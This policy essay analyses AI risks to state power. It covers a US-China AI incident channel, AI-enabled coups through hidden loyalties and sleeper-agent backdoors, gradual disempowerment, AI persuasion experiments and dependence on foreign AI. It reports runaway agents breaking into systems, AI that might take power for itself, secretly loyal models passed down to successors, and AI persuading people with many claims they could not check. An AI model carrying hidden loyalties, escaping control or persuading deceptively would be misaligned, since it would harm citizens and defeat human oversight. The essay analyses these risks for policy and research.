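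Compensation would not stop an AI system that was still running. Some governments, including that of the United States, claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the group. Many other states reject this claim. A government facing a runaway AI in a foreign data centre might be tempted to extend the claim to justify bombing the data centre, which the host country would regard as an act of war.

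### The US-China incident channel

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, American and Chinese officials were discussing a way to warn each other about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the two governments held high-level talks in California in 2023 and authorised more in Switzerland the following year. In Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

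The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the dialogue until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both the US and Chinese governments. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen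 after an alert.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected alerts only for more serious incidents, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents to them.

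States have agreed to give such warnings before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and within five months states had agreed on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. A cyberattack by a runaway AI may not leave a sign as unmistakable as that radiation.

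A warning would also have to be believable, because a government that had ordered an attack could claim it was an accident. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a runaway AI was responsible and an 80 percent chance that the rival ordered the attack. An innocent rival would certainly call it an accident, but a guilty one might do so half the time, so hearing that claim after the attack would raise the victim's estimate of the chance of a runaway AI only to 33 percent. A guilty rival would rarely give a warning before the victim had noticed anything. If it did so 5 percent of the time, and an innocent rival did so half the time, an early warning would raise the estimate to 71 percent. The channel could therefore help a lot if both governments monitored their companies closely enough to give early warnings, but fairly little if they used it only to explain themselves afterwards.

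Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In Xinhua's vaguer account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, the subject that had derailed the talks in Switzerland.

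As of late November, there was no public sign that the channel was working or that the round of AI talks due that month had taken place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Trump and Xi were next due to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

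## Loss of state power without an attack

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's network. But a state could also lose its independence, or its ability to act, with no incident to report. A few people might take it over from within, or its rulers might stop needing its citizens. Citizens might distrust their government and one another so much that the state could do very little. A country might also come to depend on AI that somebody abroad can switch off.

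These look like matters for domestic politics or trade policy. They become problems for other states only if something carries them across a border.

### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials put President Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

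Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this safeguard. They assume that AI will surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that robots will be able to replace soldiers. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of such an AI by 2030. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. A leader with these AI systems and robots could manage without the officers, civil servants and engineers whose cooperation even dictators have needed until now.

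The AI would also have to obey the plotters, and Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. During a crisis, a head of state might insist that military robots follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, without anyone deciding which takes priority. The head of an AI company might tell its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army would eventually buy models that had it.

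A few executives or officials might also keep the strongest models to themselves. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. If that happened, anyone four months behind would face a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that making a leading model secretly loyal to someone without coworkers noticing would currently be very hard.

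Plotters would also need AI they could trust. OpenAI failed to keep its own agents out of Hugging Face's systems, and a company in that position can hardly be confident that its AI would carry out a coup and then hand over power. Davidson and colleagues agree that people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously unreliable AI, but they reply that such a coup might still succeed at first, and that the AI might later seize power for itself. The difficulty of controlling AI is therefore some protection against careful plotters but not much against reckless ones.

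AI could even make coups harder. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to bribe or frighten than a soldier. Whether AI has this effect depends largely on what governments require when they buy such systems. Davidson and colleagues want rules in place before the systems are capable enough to matter.

They also want armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10 percent chance of having a hidden loyalty in its systems. The chance that all three are compromised is one in a thousand, but the chance that at least one is compromised is about 27 percent. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Having several suppliers would therefore help only if the uncompromised systems could and would resist the compromised ones.

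Davidson and colleagues fear that a coup in the country leading in AI could end with its new rulers controlling the rest of the world. That would require a dominance over nuclear-armed rivals that Fearon thinks unlikely. A more ordinary danger is that rulers who needed neither voters nor willing soldiers would have fewer reasons to avoid a war.

A foreign government could also sponsor the coup. In 1953 American and British intelligence officers helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, but they relied on Iranian officers, politicians and hired crowds. An intelligence service that could put a hidden loyalty into another country's military AI would need far fewer local accomplices. Davidson and colleagues think that major powers will probably have some insiders in one another's top AI projects. A country that imported its military AI would be even more exposed, because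 the foreign supplier could build in the hidden loyalty. Such a coup would be an international security problem even if no foreign soldier crossed the border.

### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control of their governments without anybody plotting to take it. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, but perhaps more because states need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials decide how to apply the law. States that wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of this work, governments would lose many of their reasons to serve citizens, and AI surveillance would make it easier to stop protests before they grew.

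People could lose influence over their government without becoming poorer. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate and workers receive 60 percent of it, roughly the share American workers have received for over a century. If every worker refused to pay, the government would lose 60 percent of its revenue. Now suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large while the workers' share falls to 6 percent. Workers would earn as much in total as before, but their refusal to pay would cost the government only 6 percent of its revenue.

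Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people struggle to afford necessities, even though their country looks rich.

No state has yet run mainly on AI labour. The closest comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing their citizens. Scholars have published hundreds of studies of the political effects of such wealth since 2001 (Ross 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*). In an earlier version of that review, Ross found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. He also linked petroleum to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

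Haber and Menaldo (2009) object that comparing oil-rich countries with others at one moment is a poor way to find out what oil causes, since the countries differ in many other respects. They instead followed individual countries over long periods and found that when a country came to depend more on natural resources, its democracy did not tend to weaken, nor was its transition from authoritarian rule less complete.

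Andersen and Ross replied that this might be true of the period before the 1970s but not of the years since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments of developing countries took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. They argue that oil hindered democracy only after this change. Other scholars think the apparent worldwide pattern comes from particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

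If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI may depend on who collects the profits. A government that can tax hugely profitable AI companies could resemble an oil state. But if foreign AI replaced a country's workers and the profits went abroad, its government would lose tax revenue with little to replace it. It would still have reasons to serve its citizens but might not have the money to do so. Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on governments funded by taxes from AI, but lost revenue may be the more likely problem for countries with no large AI companies.

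The comparison with oil is also limited because Ross's finding is about how long autocracies last, not whether established democracies decay. Norway was a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is. But even with oil money, Norway needed people to staff its police, courts and tax offices, and AI might be able to do those jobs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the loss of human influence could reinforce itself but leave out the opposing forces. People who saw that they were losing influence would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, as they have during earlier technological changes. The local campaigns that led developers to cancel American data centres in early 2026 are a small example.

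Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this, arguing that resistance in one area is hard to sustain when other areas push the opposite way. If voters try to protect jobs by law, for instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on changing public opinion. The companies then grow richer and can spend more. This could wear down a weak opposition, but it does not explain why a majority that still had the vote would fail to act for decades.

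Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the decline in state power would be smooth and unnoticed, and it gives little reason to expect a peaceful change.

The damage from gradual disempowerment would be mostly domestic, but rivalry between states could help cause it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that keep people in charge of defence, economic policy and regulation to fall behind those that hand more of this work to AI. Two rival governments might both prefer to keep human officials, yet each might replace them for fear that the other would. This is a form of the security dilemma, and neither government could escape it alone without accepting some risk.

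Pruet and colleagues interviewed national-security experts who worried that AI would make it politically easier for governments to go to war. A government that risked few soldiers' lives and hardly depended on its taxpayers would have less to fear from starting a war.

### Persuasion and public trust

AI could also help small groups to spread distrust, a danger that Fearon calls "mass subversion". In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he expects more scepticism and division, and calls it "fanciful" that AI would quickly make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wants. He thinks social media in democracies have already produced dozens of closed accounts of reality and convinced many people that nobody can be trusted.

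His forecast comes true only if AI is good at changing minds, the people who use it reach a large audience, and the resulting distrust stops a government from doing its work. There is good experimental evidence only about AI's ability to change minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

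The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group (points) | Additional change when AI did the persuading (points) |
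|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

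The total number of claims a persuader made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at noticing which persuaders were inaccurate.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

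Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

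These careful experiments show that AI can beat very good human persuaders in a text conversation, but they are much weaker evidence for mass subversion. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies, not whether participants trusted their government or their neighbours any less. The participants had also agreed to take part for pay, and few people would otherwise give a stranger 14 minutes to argue with them about politics. Campaigns on opposite sides might also partly cancel each other out.

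Persuasion that fades could still matter if people talked to the same AI every week, but nobody knows whether the effects would build up. The company behind a popular chatbot would be better placed to try this than a foreign agent starting conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such a company could influence many debates by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

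Cheap AI labour would help small groups most. A million conversations of 14 minutes each take about 233,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 130 people. A large government could easily hire that many, but most extremist groups could not. This fits Fearon's emphasis on individuals and small groups. A small group would still have to find a million people willing to talk.

When a country's own parties or activists spread distrust, the problem is mainly domestic. Foreign sponsorship makes it international, but the sponsor is often hard to identify. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign promoting the winning candidate. Romanian officials suspected Russia, which denied involvement. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. The suspicion was enough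 to cancel the election, and many Romanians then distrusted the court.

Fearon expects international agreements to help even less here than with biological weapons. States, as well as small groups, would be tempted to use AI for propaganda, so governments would be asking one another to give up something many of them want.

### Dependence on foreign AI

A country with a stable government and trusting citizens could still lose some of its independence by relying on a foreign AI supplier. According to Davidson and colleagues, only three developers had led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, by April 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are American or American-owned. If a country's hospitals, tax office and army came to rely on such models, the supplier's government could threaten to cut off access unless the country changed its policy on matters such as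 trade or military bases.

A threat to cut off a country's access to foreign AI would work only if losing the AI would do serious harm before the country could replace it, and if the supplier's government were willing to damage its own companies' business. The amount of harm would depend on what the country was getting from abroad.

| What comes from abroad | What happens if the supplier stops | What the country could do |
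|---|---|---|
| A model running in a foreign data centre | The service ends at once | Switch to another supplier, or run a downloadable model if it has enough chips |
| A downloaded model running on the country's own chips | The model keeps working but gradually becomes outdated | Keep using it while looking for a newer one |
| Advanced chips | Existing chips keep working, but the country cannot easily add more | Use its chips more sparingly, or buy less advanced ones elsewhere |

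Governments and companies withheld digital services or AI technology several times in 2025 and 2026, though for different reasons. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close partners, but even some NATO members, such as Poland, faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, and in November 2026 it tightened restrictions on China's access to chips.

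Companies made some of these decisions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. That September, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by an Israeli military unit, after press reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. In the same month, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

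In the clearest case of coercion, which did not involve AI models, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025 and suspended its access to some commercial satellite images. About a week later, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help. The United States had also paused weapons deliveries, so nobody can say how much the loss of information contributed to Ukraine's decision. But the episode shows that even a friendly government may cut off a digital service during a war to get its way.

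The 1973 oil embargo is an older precedent. Arab producers cut their output and refused to sell to countries that supported Israel. Japan, which imported almost all of its oil, moved publicly towards the Arab position within weeks. The countries under embargo could still get oil by tanker from other producers. A company that runs an AI model in its own data centre can cut off a single customer much more precisely.

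However, countries can protect themselves. Anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable model, and falling costs help followers catch up. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls to about a third each year. If the price of computing stayed the same, a model that cost $900 million to train would cost $100 million two years later. Threatening a cut-off would also lead other customers to look for different suppliers, and China would probably be glad to be one.

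A copy of a model is not much use without chips to run it. Pruet and colleagues point out that newer models can solve some problems only by using a lot of computing for each answer. Two countries with the same model could therefore get very different results from it. One of the main uncertainties they identify is whether computing will become a decisive resource for national power. They estimated in early 2026 that the United States had more than five million chips dedicated to AI, but they did not think that output on this scale had yet changed the foundations of any nation's power.

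While AI progress is slow, a state that loses access to the newest models may only be inconvenienced by having to use a two-year-old one. But if AI greatly sped up its own development, a model that old could be nearly useless against a rival's newest cyberattacks, and the threat of cutting off access would be much more powerful.

Of these ways to lose power, dependence on foreign AI most clearly arises from relations between states, but it remains an ordinary trade matter until someone uses it for coercion. A government could reduce the danger fairly cheaply by keeping a downloaded model and enough chips to run essential services in an emergency. Most governments would also have to import the chips, so they would need to buy them before a dispute began.
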